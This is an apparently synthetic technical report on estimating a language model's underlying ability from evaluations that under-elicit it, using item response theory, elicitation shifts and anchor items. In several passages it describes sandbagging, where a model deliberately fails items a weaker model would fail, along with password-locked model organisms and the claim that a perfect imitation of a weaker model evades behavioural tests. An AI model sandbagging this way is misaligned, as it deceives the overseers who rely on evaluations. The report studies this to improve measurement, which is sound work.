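# Estimating a language model's underlying ability when test items under-elicit its performance

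## Ability, performance and items that under-elicit

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. To evaluate a language model, the evaluator collects tasks, called items, whose results can be checked, runs the model on each, and marks each result right or wrong. The marks for several models form a table with one row per model and one column per item, which psychometricians (specialists in mental measurement) call a response matrix. A model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right, and developers usually publish this figure.

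*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford University textbook, distinguishes scoring from measuring. The height of a mercury column is a score, and it measures temperature because physicists understand how heat makes mercury expand. A benchmark (a published set of test items) also produces a score, but evaluators often have no comparable explanation for why one model scores 86% and another 84%.

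A model's score may depend partly on how it is tested. The evaluator writes the prompt around each question, chooses the answer format, decides which tools the model gets and how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) it may use, and writes the software that extracts the answer from the output. Together with any extra training or intervention, these choices make up the elicitation condition, and an accuracy figure describes a model under one such condition. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of 18,574 academic records that evaluate language models, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation settings describes only a testing configuration. Readers can rarely determine missing settings themselves. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclose whether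 reasoning was turned on.

Evaluators want to know the ability behind the score because people will use the model under conditions that differ from the test's. A customer may write a better prompt, and an attacker may pay for more computing time or find a way around the refusals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that a score taken with too little computing time can make a model look weaker than it would be in realistic use, and that this error matters more as models get harder tasks and more autonomy.

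A test condition under-elicits a model's performance when the model succeeds less often under it than its ability would allow. This definition depends on the meaning of "ability", which philosophers and measurement researchers disagree about.

### What "ability" can mean

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), start from the philosophy of human abilities. An expert on Ming vases does not lose the skill of spotting forgeries when the lights are dim. In their analysis, a model is able to do something if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many queries whenever it "tries". A model counts as trying to add, with no will implied, when adding explains its output better than any other activity does. They propose a behavioural check for this, in which the output should change when the numbers in the question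 change but not when the question is reworded. A model told to print 57 whatever happens will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but this is no evidence that it is adding, because it would also print 57 for 24 + 34.

In the resulting evaluation protocol, the evaluator runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the check for trying, and sees whether any set of conditions gives reliable success on the rest. This would overestimate the ability of a model that attempted only the easy items, because its non-attempts would be discarded. Harding and Sharadin advise caution where a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. They also concede a harder case, in which training works so perfectly that a model never tries to produce hate speech under any prompt. It may still be true that this model would succeed if it tried, though most people would say it had lost the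 ability.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat ability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. Fragility can't be seen directly, but we can learn about it by finding how hard a blow the glass survives. Similarly, arithmetic ability is the relation between a problem's demands, such as the number of digits, and the probability of a right answer. They distinguish capabilities, which show up as demands vary, from propensities, which show up as incentives vary. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Under the dispositional view, an evaluator has to do more than search for one good condition. They have to specify in advance which features make a task hard. They also have to specify what is being measured, because a bare model,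 a model behind a content filter and a full commercial product have different dispositions.

The least demanding view treats ability as a common factor. Models that do well on some items tend to do well on others, and "ability" is the single number that best accounts for this pattern. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes approaches that derive such quantities from a population of AI systems using factor analysis or item response theory. These approaches are attractive because they need only a response matrix. Voudouris and colleagues object that the resulting numbers are circular. A high difficulty means only that many systems failed the item, and a low ability means only that a system failed items others tended to solve. Adding stronger models to the data changes the estimates, even though the original models have not changed.

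The choice between these views determines what counts as under-elicitation. Suppose a model fails a set of chemistry questions but answers them correctly after a little further training, or fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its parameters and architecture, so they treat the fine-tuned model as a new model and don't count its success as the original model's. But they add in a footnote that if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, the success is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, and that the amount of computation needed might indicate how hard the ability is to elicit. A dispositional account leads to a similar conclusion because the evaluator is supposed to hold the system fixed and vary only its context. A safety evaluator can still define the system differently from the start, for example as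 the model plus any training that a thief of its parameters could add with little computation. On the common-factor view, the fine-tuned model is another row in the table.

The three views also differ on refusals. Harding and Sharadin consider a refusal a non-attempt that leaves the ability intact. Voudouris and colleagues would look for its cause among the incentives and classify it as a matter of propensity. In a plain factor analysis, a refusal counts as a zero, the same as any other failure.

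For estimating ability from a flawed test, the conditional account provides the better target, and the dispositional account adds a needed constraint. This report therefore uses ability, written θ (theta), to mean how well a model with fixed parameters would do on the kind of task in question if it tried, under a reference condition that the evaluator has stated, including tools and token budget. Under this definition, success after fine-tuning is evidence about θ, weighted by how much training it took. Common-factor methods can still be used to calculate an estimate, but it should be called "ability" only when there is independent reason to think that the items elicited the model's performance properly.

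### Why items under-elicit

Many causes of under-elicitation are incidental features of the test, such as the answer format, the wording of the prompt, the software that parses the answer, a missing tool or a token budget that runs out. As *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out, one failed item may reflect unstable generation, ambiguous wording or a parsing fault, and only a pattern over similar items supports a diagnosis. Unstable generation is the least worrying of these because chance failures average out over repeated runs, whereas a parsing fault recurs every time.

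*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a parsing fault that sharply lowered measured accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee gave five small language models 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a four-option multiple-choice science benchmark, under five versions of the prompt, and scored each output by its first character. Mean accuracy was 0.796 under four of the prompts. The fifth prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and mean accuracy fell to 0.142, with all five models below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. The models knew as much science as before, but their outputs now opened with words like "The" or "Looking", which the scorer marked wrong whatever answer came later. When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same outputs for phrases such as "Final answer", accuracy rose to 0.755. When they instead added that phrase to the end of each output and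 made the model produce one letter, accuracy reached 0.808.

Even the repairs gave different scores for at least one model. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.710 after the text search and 0.896 with the forced letter, because some of its outputs became repetitive before the token limit cut them off, which caused errors in the search. An evaluator who stopped at the first repair would still have underestimated the model by almost 19 percentage points.

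Wording alone can lower scores by a comparable amount. On SST-2, a benchmark in which the model classifies the sentiment of short texts, Karmakar and Chatterjee found a gap of 50 percentage points between Mistral-7B's best and worst results over four prompts for the same task. For Phi-4-mini, about half its size, the gap was 8.4 points. The result of comparing the two models on a single prompt therefore depends heavily on the prompt chosen. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Shah and Chaudhari (2025) tried five prompting methods on six larger models and seven benchmarks, and similarly concluded that the choice of prompt can materially change a leaderboard. Prompts also help in different ways. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a few worked examples can get a model to attempt the right task, while a request for step-by-step reasoning raises the chance that an attempt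 succeeds.

The effect of a missing tool is harder to isolate. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate from public comparisons that a model without tools keeps 69% of its performance on a software-engineering benchmark. As they acknowledge, the two results they compare come from different models, so the figure also reflects differences between the models. Their calculation of how small losses accumulate is more useful. If nine settings each preserve 95% of performance and the losses are independent, 63% is left. Real settings interact and can compensate for one another, so the calculation is only a warning that minor compromises can add up.

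The most extensive recent evidence is on token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budget to 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults, let models summarise their earlier work when the context filled up, and allowed repeated submissions. Performance rose substantially on benchmarks in cybersecurity, mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line work. AISI expresses the cybersecurity result as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model has an 80% chance of success. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to around 4 hours with 50 million. Long tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the hardest items first. Newer models also gained more from a larger budget than older ones, so no single correction for a tight budget would be right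 for every model.

Some evaluators accept this loss. AISI kept the 2.5-million-token cap in its time-horizon tests although it knew that the cap and a simple agent scaffold (the software that lets a model act in steps) understate what models can do. Without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

More tokens do not always help, and a low score on a small budget does not prove hidden ability. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a substantially larger budget barely improved one model's score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges; the model may simply have been using its tokens unproductively. Attempts to elicit more can also overstate ability. In one of their two main conditions, McFadyen and colleagues told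 the model after each submission whether it was correct, and allowed up to 999 submissions. This is fair if real users will have such a check, as programmers with unit tests do. Otherwise, part of the gain comes from making the task easier. The team sensibly removed multiple-choice questions from one of the benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, since a model with that many tries and accurate feedback can answer a four-option question by elimination.

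Refusal, by contrast, comes from training. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards outputs that people prefer, partly to make it decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin give several reasons to think this training preserves the underlying ability: it changes the parameters little compared with earlier training, further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and suitable prompts bypass it. A model may therefore score low on a biology test full of questions that sound dangerous, even though it could answer most of them.

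Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, either by the model's own choice or because someone instructed or trained it to underperform. Unlike a parsing fault, sandbagging can produce wrong answers that follow a plan. For example, the model might fail the items that a weaker model would fail, so that its results look normal. To study such cases, researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw, such as hidden ability, so that methods can be tested against a known truth. One example is a password-locked model, which is trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a certain string.

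### The two-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply one of the simplest to language models, the two-parameter model or 2PL:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

P is the probability that a model of ability θ answers the item correctly. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which this probability is one half. Its discrimination, a, is a positive number that sets how steeply the probability rises as ability passes b. An item with low discrimination barely separates strong models from weak ones, and Hofmann and colleagues found that many such items had wrong answer keys.

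For a model with θ = 1 and an item with b = 0 and a = 1.2, a(θ − b) = 1.2 and P = 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or about 0.77. The quantity inside σ is the logit of success, the natural logarithm of the odds P / (1 − P). An even chance is 0 logits. A one-logit change covers fewer percentage points near the ends of the percentage scale than in the middle. Going from 50% to 73% adds one logit, and so does going from 88% to 95%. The first-character scorer lowered the five models' accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 1.36 to −1.80 logits, a drop of more than three logits. That figure comes from averages over many questions, so it is only a rough guide to the effect on any one question.

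Hofmann and colleagues estimate a model's ability, θ, from a whole row of answers by multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers and finding the ability that makes the observed row most likely, with an adjustment towards values that were plausible beforehand. Multiplying is valid only under local independence, the assumption that once ability is fixed, getting one item right does not change the model's probability of getting another right. Several questions on one text passage can break this assumption. So can a parser that fails on every numerical answer, because those items are then all marked wrong for a reason other than ability.

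Two models with the same percentage correct can have different ability estimates, even on a very short test. Suppose three items all have difficulty 0 and have discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2. One model answers only the first two correctly, and another answers only the last two correctly, so both score 67%. Without the adjustment for prior plausibility, the most likely ability is the value at which the 2PL's expected sum of discriminations for correctly answered items equals the observed sum. This gives −0.19 for the first model and 1.35 for the second, which is higher because the second model answered the more discriminating items correctly. The same weighting magnifies the effect of faults on highly discriminating items. If a parser wrongly failed the second model on the third item, its accuracy would drop to 33% and its estimated ability to −0.63, nearly two logits lower.

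Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, criticises the plain average for treating all items as interchangeable. He argues that a count of correct answers only ranks models, whereas IRT places them on a scale with a unit, the logit. He also writes that harder items should count for more, but under the 2PL, when two models take the same items, only the discriminations weight the answers. Difficulty affects the comparison when models take different items, since 60% on a hard set can then indicate more ability than 80% on an easy one.

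Even with these refinements, the formula has no term for the elicitation condition. IRT was developed in educational testing, where candidates normally want to pass and an examiner can read an answer written in the wrong box. Applied unchanged to language models, the 2PL treats every wrong answer as a sign of lower ability or a harder item. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* provides some evidence that this leaves out a systematic influence on performance, since its predictions improved when they took account of propensities as well as capabilities.

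The missing quantity is the elicitation shift δ (delta), the number of logits by which under-elicitation lowers a model's chance of success on an item, so that P = σ(a(θ − b) − δ). With δ = 2, the model in the earlier example has a 31% chance of success instead of the 77% it would have with full elicitation. A fully elicited model with an ability of −0.67 would also have a 31% chance on that item, and the original model would have the same chance on an item of difficulty 1.67 that fully elicited its ability.

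## What a table of right and wrong answers can reveal

The elicitation shift can differ between models and between items, so every cell of a response matrix has its own. For model i and item j,

logit P_ij = a_j(θ_i − b_j) − δ_ij

Evaluators see only right and wrong answers, from which they must infer the quantities on the right-hand side of this formula. Even if they ran every model on every item thousands of times and so knew each probability P_ij almost exactly, they could not calculate the shifts, because many combinations of ability, difficulty and shift produce the same probabilities. Statisticians say that such quantities are not identified.

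### Where a shift leaves a trace

Suppose a test has 20 items, each with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and evaluators know these values from testing other models. A fully elicited model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of answering each item correctly and an expected score of 14.6. If a poor prompt lowers its logit by 2 on every item, the chance drops to 27% and the expected score to 5.4. An evaluator who fits the 2PL without allowing for this shift then solves 20σ(θ) = 5.4 and estimates θ = −1. But a fully elicited model with an ability of −1 also has a 27% chance on every item, so nothing calculated from the answers could separate the two models.

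The same thing happens on any test where δ_ij = a_j·c for every item. The right-hand side becomes a_j((θ_i − c) − b_j), which is the ordinary 2PL for a model whose ability is c logits lower.

When every model loses the same number of logits on an item, so that δ_ij = d_j, the formula becomes a_j(θ_i − (b_j + d_j/a_j)), and a badly worded question looks like a difficult one in the table. Comparisons between the models still hold because the loss is the same for all of them. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, studied the opposite fault, in which test questions leak into training data and models memorise them. They ranked 47 public models on original benchmark questions and again on paraphrases, and the two rankings correlated at 0.997. They conclude that leaked questions mostly raise all the scores together. The correlation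 would be just as high if the models had memorised very little, so it is better evidence about the ranking than about the amount of memorisation.

A shift that all earlier models share distorts the ability estimate of a new model that takes the test under better conditions. Hofmann and colleagues estimate a new model's ability using item parameters fitted to earlier models. Suppose that all the earlier models lost 2 logits on an item with a true difficulty of 0. The item's fitted difficulty would be 2, and a fully elicited new model with θ = 1 would appear to have an ability of 3, judging by that item alone.

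Only a shift confined to some models and some items leaves a trace in the table. Take models A and B, items 1 and 2, and discriminations of 1, and compare how much better each model does on item 1 than on item 2:

(logit P_A1 − logit P_A2) − (logit P_B1 − logit P_B2) = (δ_A2 − δ_A1) − (δ_B2 − δ_B1)

The abilities and difficulties cancel, so the result is zero unless the shifts differ. Psychometricians call this pattern differential item functioning (DIF), in which an item is harder for one group of test-takers than for another of equal ability. Bechger and Maris (2014), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, define DIF by pairs of items because, they argue, observations identify the relative difficulties of items but not the difficulty of any one item.

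Now suppose the shift of 2 affects our model only on items 11 to 20, while the other models have no shift. The contrast is 2 for every pair that takes one item from each half. This is harder to see in a single run, because the model should get about 7.3 items right in the first half and 2.7 in the second, and this gap of 4.6 has a standard deviation of 2.0.

Even a clear contrast has more than one possible cause, since the model may know less about the topic of items 11 to 20. This ambiguity remains in more flexible statistical models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the Rasch model, a simpler relative of the 2PL in which all items discriminate equally. It then places every language model and every item in a shared space, where a greater distance between a model and an item means a lower chance of success. Much like δ_ij, these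 distances can show where a language model does worse than its overall performance suggests, but a missing skill and a faulty prompt could produce the same distance.

### The constant that the answers leave open

Suppose the evaluator has ruled out a missing skill and knows that the contrast comes from faulty elicitation. The size of each shift is still unknown. With discriminations of 1, add any constant c to the model's ability and the same c to all of its shifts:

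(θ_i + c − b_j) − (δ_ij + c) = θ_i − b_j − δ_ij

Every probability stays the same. When discriminations differ, the shift on item j has to rise by a_j·c instead.

In the 20-item test with ten shifted items, the expected score is 7.3 + 2.7 = 10, and an evaluator who ignores the shift estimates θ = 0. Each row below gives another explanation of the same data, with a 73% chance of a correct answer on each of items 1 to 10 and a 27% chance on each of items 11 to 20.

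| Ability θ | Shift on items 1–10 | Shift on items 11–20 | Assumption that leads to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | 0 | Items 11–20 are sound |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | The shifts average zero |
| 1 (the truth) | 0 | 2 | Items 1–10 are sound |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | All items under-elicit, the first ten by 2 |

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) describe this problem for two groups of test-takers in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, writing the shift with the opposite sign. Citing an earlier theorem, they note that only the constant is left undetermined if the test has at least three items and both groups are very large. This holds when the fault changes only the items' difficulty. If it also changes their discriminations, the unit of the scale becomes uncertain too.

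An evaluator may not know which models the fault affects. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) covers this case and finds the same free constant. It also finds a second ambiguity, which is that swapping the group labels doesn't change the fit. For example, if half the models in a table do relatively badly on items 11 to 20, a tight token budget may have hurt them on those items, or the other half may have memorised the items.

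### Assumptions that fix the constant

The most direct remedy is an anchor item, which evaluators assume works equally well for all groups or conditions. If item 1 is an anchor, its shift is zero, and adding a constant would make it nonzero, so one anchor is enough in principle. In the example, an anchor from the first ten items gives the correct θ = 1, while one wrongly chosen from the second ten gives −1. A supposed anchor with a shift of δ lowers the ability estimate by δ/a_j.

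Choosing anchors from the response data requires further assumptions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares English benchmarks with their translations, and uses as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. This is a reasonable way to avoid individual bad translations. But if a poor prompt made every item in one language harder by the same amount, the ranks would not change, and the anchors would shift with the other items. Evaluators therefore need a reason from the test's design to trust an anchor.

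Another option is to assume that the shifts average zero. *Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (Halpin, 2024) explains how this works for two groups. Each item gives its own estimate of the difference in average ability between the groups, and the plain mean of these estimates is correct if the items' errors cancel. That might be roughly true of translation errors, which can make a question easier or harder. It is a poor assumption for under-elicitation, where nearly all the errors make questions harder. If no shift is negative, the shifts can average zero only if every one is zero.

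Robust scaling assumes instead that the largest group of items that agree with each other is sound. Halpin's procedure starts from a provisional value for the ability difference and gives more weight to items whose own implied values are closer to it. Items too far away get a weight of zero. The procedure then recalculates the weighted average and repeats until the result settles. Halpin proves that with enough test-takers, the estimate approaches the value on which the most items agree. Fewer than half of the items may be faulty if the faulty ones all err by the same amount, but two sound items are enough if the faulty ones all err by different amounts.

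Halpin (2022), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, simulated the less favourable case, in which the errors are equal, with 16 items and 500 test-takers per group. The false alarm rate stayed acceptable until seven of the 16 items were faulty. For a single language model, repeated runs would have to replace the 500 test-takers.

Chen and colleagues choose the constant that minimizes the sum of the absolute shifts. When all items discriminate equally, this is guaranteed to work if more than half are sound. Highly discriminating items count for more in the sum, so if the largest discrimination is twice the smallest, the guarantee requires more than two-thirds of the items to be sound.

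Both rules depend heavily on how many items are shifted. In the 20-item test, given enough runs, both would find θ = 1 with nine shifted items and θ = −1 with eleven. With exactly ten, robust scaling has two equally good solutions, 1 and −1. As Halpin puts it, the faulty and the sound items have "flipped", and only an external criterion can decide between them. The sum of absolute shifts can't decide between them either, because it is 20 for every ability between −1 and 1.

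Under-elicitation often resembles Halpin's less favourable case. A parser that rejects numerical answers affects all numerical items, and a token cap affects all long tasks. The guarantee for items that all err differently is therefore of limited use here, and an evaluator needs reason to believe that such faults affect less than half of the test.

### A lower bound without an upper one

A weaker assumption is that δ_ij is never negative, meaning that test conditions can hide ability but cannot create the appearance of it. Rearranging the formula then gives, for every item,

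θ_i ≥ b_j + logit(P_ij)/a_j

The item with the largest right-hand side gives the best bound. In the example with ten shifted items, the first ten give θ ≥ 1 and the others give only θ ≥ −1, so the true ability is at least 1. This excludes the first two rows of the table above, but not θ = 3, or θ = 10 with shifts of 9 and 11. Non-negative shifts therefore give only a lower bound on ability.

If even one item elicits the model's full ability, the bound equals θ, and the evaluator does not have to know which item it is. If all twenty items are shifted, the bound is −1, which is valid but two logits below θ. The bound applies to true success probabilities, which the evaluator has to estimate. A single right answer gives an observed success rate of 100%, whose logit is infinite, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. The evaluator would need repeated runs, or groups of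 items likely to share the same fault.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches a similar one-sided result without IRT. He describes each agent by the inputs it can tell apart. If a model makes at least as many distinctions as its evaluator, it can answer as though it made fewer, but a model that makes fewer cannot fake the missing ones. An evaluator who sees only behaviour therefore cannot detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. The model with all twenty items shifted is a simple example. Mahran's proof concerns the ability to distinguish inputs, which is necessary for a task but not sufficient. It also assumes that the model can carry out any logically possible imitation, whereas real models may imitate badly enough to be caught. Still, he concludes, in line with the 2PL result, that anyone who argues from behavioural tests alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability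 has to assume that the model was cooperating.

Memorised questions invalidate the lower bound because their shift is negative. If our model with θ = 1 has memorised one question well enough to gain 3 logits, its chance of answering correctly is 98%, and the formula wrongly gives θ ≥ 4. Guessing has a similar effect on hard multiple-choice items. If a four-option question has a difficulty of 5 and the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, its success rate is about 26%. The 2PL doesn't account for guessing, so the implied bound is again about 4. Inflated difficulties, as in the earlier example of a newcomer tested under better conditions, also make the bound too high.

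Xiao and Cheng first tried to find memorised questions by comparing models released before a benchmark with models released after it. In one dataset of 12 models, no model predated nine of the 11 benchmarks. In a larger dataset, the earlier models were few and weak, and the estimated effect changed sign depending on the averaging method. They then compared each model's accuracy on the original questions and on paraphrases of them. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrases.

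To check this, Xiao and Cheng used models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After they corrected for differences in difficulty, leaked questions raised accuracy on the originals by 18.7 percentage points relative to the paraphrases. The effect for clean models, trained only on legitimate material, was −1.2 points. The correction mattered a lot on HellaSwag, a benchmark about choosing plausible endings, where paraphrasing made the questions harder and even clean models had a gap of about 21 points. The comparison missed models trained on the paraphrases themselves, which Xiao and Cheng could detect only with newly written questions.

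### Why more of the same data does not help

Adding more items of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce its bias. With all twenty items shifted, the estimate of −1 has a standard error of about 0.50 logits. With 2,000 such items, the standard error falls to 0.05, but the estimate is still −1. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation with eight questionnaire items, four of which worked differently in two groups. More items made the estimates steadier, but averaging the items still gave a biased comparison. The remedy was to model the difference explicitly, using the four sound items as anchors.

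Testing more models does not determine the constant either. Models tested under the same faulty condition only confirm the inflated difficulties. Fully elicited models help establish the true difficulties, which makes an uneven shift in another model easier to see, but that model's constant is still undetermined. Birney, Beckmann and colleagues (2022) argue more generally, in *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised*, that researchers should plan for the effects of their testing methods before they collect data.

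Information from outside the table helps, including information about the model's background. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) shows that the same total score can imply different expected abilities for members of two groups, even when every item works identically in both, because the groups may differ in average ability. So an evaluator who knows that similar models average θ = 1 has some reason to expect an ability above −1 from a model that scored 5 out of 20. But this reasoning would raise the estimate just as much for a model that is actually weak.

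Comparing a score with the success rate of random guessing can also reveal hidden knowledge. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from clinical tests for faked impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions should score at chance, and scoring reliably below chance requires knowing which answers to avoid. When told to underperform, the small language models in that study favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The test would also miss a score of 5.4 out of 20 on four-option questions, where guessing gives 5 on average. But a below-chance score doesn't always mean hidden knowledge, since the first-character scorer in Karmakar and Chatterjee's experiment produced one by misreading the outputs.

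Testing the same model on the same item under a second elicitation condition gives more direct evidence. Ability and difficulty stay the same, so the change in logits equals the reduction in the shift. An improvement of 2 logits means the original shift was at least 2, provided that the new condition doesn't give away the answer. It equals the whole shift only if the model performs at its full ability under the new condition. Password-locked models are built to allow this comparison. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers used the password to show that a model was underperforming rather than incapable. Auditors who did not know which models were sandbagging relied at first on transcripts, prompting and probes (small classifiers applied to a model's internal signals), and misclassified all but one of the models.

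## Designing the test and calibrating its items

The design of a test can supply some of the information that a single table of answers lacks. If the evaluator gives every item under several elicitation conditions, each probability gets a third index, k, for the condition:

logit P_ijk = a_j(θ_i − b_j) − δ_ijk

Comparing conditions shows how the shift changes between them. One condition should be the reference, but its own shift may not be zero, so the design also needs anchor items and models whose ability the evaluator already knows.

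### Conditions, repeats and items

Changing one setting at a time takes the fewest runs, but it can lead an evaluator to blame the wrong setting. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's experiment, someone who varied only the prompt would have concluded that step-by-step reasoning made the models worse at science. Testing every combination of prompt and scorer shows that the problem comes from pairing that prompt with the first-character scorer. Four prompts, three token budgets and two scorers make 24 combinations, but they need only 12 sets of runs if the full outputs are saved, because the evaluator can apply both scorers to the same text.

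Each combination needs repeated runs, since a model that samples its words at random may solve an item once and fail it the next time. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) cites evidence that the probabilities a model reports can vary between identical queries even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove this randomness.

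Suppose a bad prompt lowers a model's logit on an item from 1 to −1, so that its chance of answering correctly falls from 73% to 27%. With five runs per condition, the estimated difference has a standard error of roughly 1.4 logits, not much smaller than the 2-logit shift. Pooling ten similar items that share the fault reduces the standard error to about 0.45. It therefore helps to label items before the test by features that might make them prone to particular faults, such as a numerical answer, a long solution or a sensitive topic, and to include several items of each kind.

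Item difficulty also matters, because the same two-logit shift lowers the success rate only from 99.8% to 98.2% on an item that the model almost always solves, and few evaluators would notice that drop. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove that in the worst case no number of repeated runs can reveal an improvement confined to a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no items. They found large gaps of this kind in many of the 25 benchmarks they examined. Adding three rewritten items per benchmark, each aimed at a gap, reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. A token cap may lower performance within a narrow range of difficulty, so an evaluator who wants to measure the loss needs items on both sides of the point where the cap takes effect.

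### How much the wording matters

Most benchmarks word each question only one way, and the same people usually wrote all the questions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that this makes it impossible to separate a model's skill on a question from its reaction to the phrasing. In their simplest statistical model, the score on an item is the sum of the language model's true success rate, a systematic effect of the wording, and random noise. If the effects of natural wordings average to zero, the mean score over many wordings approaches the true rate.

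One study tested seven open models with between one and seven billion parameters on eight tasks, such as finding a rhyme or deciding whether an argument is valid. It drew 20 variants of every question from a pool of about 150 instruction formats that human annotators had checked, and shuffled the answer options where the task had any. Each model also answered the original wording 20 times for comparison. Scores on the original differed from the mean over variants by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction depended on the model. On the rhyming task, the original wording made one Llama model's score too low and those of Qwen-7B and Gemma-4B too high, so no single correction for the task would fix the comparison. Some rankings changed too. In a test of causal judgment, the smaller of two Gemma models scored higher than the larger on the original questions but lower across the variants.

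Jo and Wilson also tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with five rewordings per question. The gaps were smaller, roughly 0 to 8 points on movie recommendations and somewhat larger on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both models are now much less capable than the best models, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

Twenty variants of each of 250 questions provide much less information than 5,000 separate questions. Jo and Wilson therefore calculate uncertainty with a clustered bootstrap. They draw questions at random with replacement, keep each question's variants together, recalculate the accuracy, and repeat this many times to see how much the accuracy varies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a quicker approximation, which estimates the equivalent number of independent answers by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where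 m is the number of answers per cluster and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. With 100 questions, ten variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 182 independent ones.

Averaging over variants can still underestimate a model's ability. Jo and Wilson prove that if the variants share a bias, their mean approaches the wrong value however many there are. For example, twenty wordings share a bias if their answers all go through the same faulty parser. The mean also describes performance under a typical wording, whereas θ refers to a stated reference condition, which may elicit much better performance.

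Reporting the highest score among several wordings overestimates the model's success rate. If 20 wordings all have a true success rate of 50% and the evaluator collects 100 independent answers to each, the highest score will be about 59% on average. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using half of the items to choose the wording and the other half to score it.

To reduce the number of questions, Jo and Wilson also use an adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the answers so far. Under the 2PL, an item's information about θ is a²P(1 − P), so the best next item is a discriminating one that the model has about an even chance of solving. Their IRT estimates separated some models that average accuracy could not, using fewer questions. But errors in the ability estimate also affect which items an adaptive test chooses. If a parser fault lowers the estimate, the program picks easier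 items, and the test may end with too few items of any kind to show where the loss occurred. Every model should therefore answer a fixed core of items under every condition before any adaptive part.

### Anchors and positive controls

An evaluator can choose anchors without looking at the scores by picking items that a particular fault could not affect. If the fault is a token cap, a question with a very short solution is a reasonable anchor. For parser faults, the evaluator could use programming tasks that are checked by running the code. For refusals, a harmless question that needs the same chemistry as a dangerous one might work. Few items will be immune to every fault, and sandbagging has no natural anchors, since a model that recognises the test can deliberately fail any item. Anchors should also be new or private, because a memorised anchor would make the other items look faulty.

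Another safeguard is a positive control, a case where the experimenter already knows the effect is present. In a capability test, the control is a reference model known to have the capability. If the procedure fails to elicit the capability from this model, its failure to elicit it from another model is very little evidence that the other model lacks it.

Kaur puts numbers on this. The paper is about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, but the calculation works for any attempt to elicit a capability. Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure succeeds on a model that has the capability, and q₀ the probability that it seems to succeed on a model that lacks it. After n independent attempts that all fail, the evaluator should multiply the odds that the model has the capability by

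Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, a single failure multiplies the odds by 1/9. An evaluator who gave the capability a 50% chance before the failure would now give it 10%. Kaur measures evidence in bits (base-2 logarithms), and this failure provides 3.17 bits. Testers would need far more prompts to get as much evidence from a fixed list if each prompt provoked harm from an unsafe model one time in a thousand, and from an acceptable model half as often. They would have to run about 4,400 prompts without any harmful replies.

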